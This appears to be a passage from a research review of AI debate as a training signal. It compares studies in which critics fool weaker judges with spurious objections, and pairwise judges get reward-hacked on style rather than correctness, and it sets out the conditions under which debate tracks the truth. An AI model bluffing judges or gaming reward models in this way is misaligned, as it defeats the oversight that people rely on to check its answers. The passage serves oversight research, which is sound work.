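A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026) had a similar design, with mathematics problems, a critic and a weaker judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator's answers became more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections.

The two results are compatible, because answers can improve without a better judge. The model of valid and bogus objections shows how. Suppose 75% of solutions are right, and the judge accepts 80% of valid objections and 30% of bogus ones. Right solutions then win 70% of the time and wrong ones 20%. If the critic becomes so forceful that the judge accepts 90% of valid objections and 75% of bogus ones, right solutions win 25% of the time and wrong ones 10%. The judge's MCC drops from 0.44 to 0.16, but right solutions still win more often than wrong ones, so training still favours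 them, though more weakly (own calculation).

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the studies mainly to how much the models had left to learn. Wells and colleagues started with Qwen3-30B, which had nearly mastered the easier set of problems, and the judge was already good at marking the solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues cut the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. In the DeepMind study, the model still had to learn to solve the problems and to criticise solutions. A critic that can still improve by finding real errors may have less need to bluff (own inference).

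The critic also came to dominate in the DeepMind runs without a word limit, so the studies agree more than their headline results suggest. The contest needs careful balancing, and nobody has yet tested both set-ups with the same models, problems and limits.

### Choosing between two answers or scoring one

In debate, the judge still evaluates a single solution. A developer could instead show the judge two solutions and reward the one it prefers, which makes the reward a plain win rate. Kenton and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test, hoping that errors would be easier to see next to a correct solution. The model hacked the judge faster than in a baseline with the same number of verdicts, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

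One likely reason is that the judge has to pick a winner even when both solutions are right or both are wrong. If each solution is right 70% of the time, independently of the other, both are right in 49% of pairs and both are wrong in 9%. Style and confidence would decide those 58% of contests (own calculation). The true share is probably higher, since two attempts at the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. A judge that scores solutions one at a time can accept both or reject both.

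*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) also reports evidence against pairwise comparisons. Adding irrelevant features that a language model judge favors reversed its preference between two answers in about 35% of cases, but changed its absolute scores in only 9%. Part of this gap may come from closely matched answers, where a small change in the judge's assessment is enough to reverse its preference (own inference).

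The image-generation study *Pref-GRPO*, by contrast, found that rewarding win rates reduced reward hacking. According to the paper, scoring each image separately creates what it calls an illusory advantage. The reward model gives similar images almost the same score, and the training algorithm divides each image's lead over the group average by the spread of the group's scores. When the spread is tiny, even a trivial lead becomes a strong training signal.

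This explanation is incomplete, because a win rate also counts a narrow win as a full win. Each of four images with scores of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703 receives the same training signal whether the algorithm uses scores or win rates. If the best image stands out with a score of 0.720 instead, its signal is 1.73 with scores and 1.34 with win rates (own calculation). The main version of *Pref-GRPO* also uses a reward model built to compare two images, which may judge close pairs better than a model that scores each image separately.

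Which kind of reward is safer depends on the task. Comparing two images of the same scene usually measures something relevant, because they nearly always differ somewhat in quality, but two solutions to a mathematics problem are often both right or both wrong. For a pass-or-fail goal such as correctness or honesty, the DeepMind test gives some reason to prefer single verdicts, but it was a small side experiment.

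### What has to hold for winning to track the truth

Evidence must be able to settle the question. In the successful experiments, the evidence was pixels, verified quotations or steps in a calculation. The bidding agents in *Evolving Deception* could also answer each other over several turns, but the client could not check either side's claims. Arnesen and colleagues note that earlier work found debate more helpful for reading comprehension than for other reasoning tasks. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a plausible one when there is no objective answer. In the watch-case example, one line of the product description settles whether the material is silicone, but only if someone in the contest can show it to the customer.

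The opponent must also be able to spot the flaw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested when adding a critic helps a weak judge, without training the debaters. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Neither the judge's ability alone nor the gap between how well the critic solved problems and how well it checked solutions predicted whether the critic would help.

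A critic that shares the generator's blind spots won't expose them, just as KataGo's games against itself never revealed its weakness with rings of stones. In the DeepMind study, both roles used the same model. This may be one reason accuracy levelled off below the level achieved with verified answers (own inference).

It is less clear whether the critic needs training too. The research group Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then simulated training with best-of-n selection. On programming tasks, choosing the solutions that a weaker judge rated highest raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy, but choosing the most damaging critiques brought almost no further gain. In DeepMind's preliminary tests, however, training against a fixed critic was no better than training without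 one. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n, can develop new tricks that a fixed critic may miss (own inference). Arcadia Alignment's main results also cover only 28 questions, and its confidence intervals don't rule out a small benefit from training the critic.

Finally, the judge must be able to understand the critic when it exposes an error. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* adds that the judge has to treat the critic's objection as a claim to verify, because a judge that only summarises the objection gains nothing even when the critic is right.

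Kenton and colleagues tested how hard it is to convince a judge of the truth. They froze the generator and trained only the critic, this time using the known answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that its verdicts may have been too hard to change.
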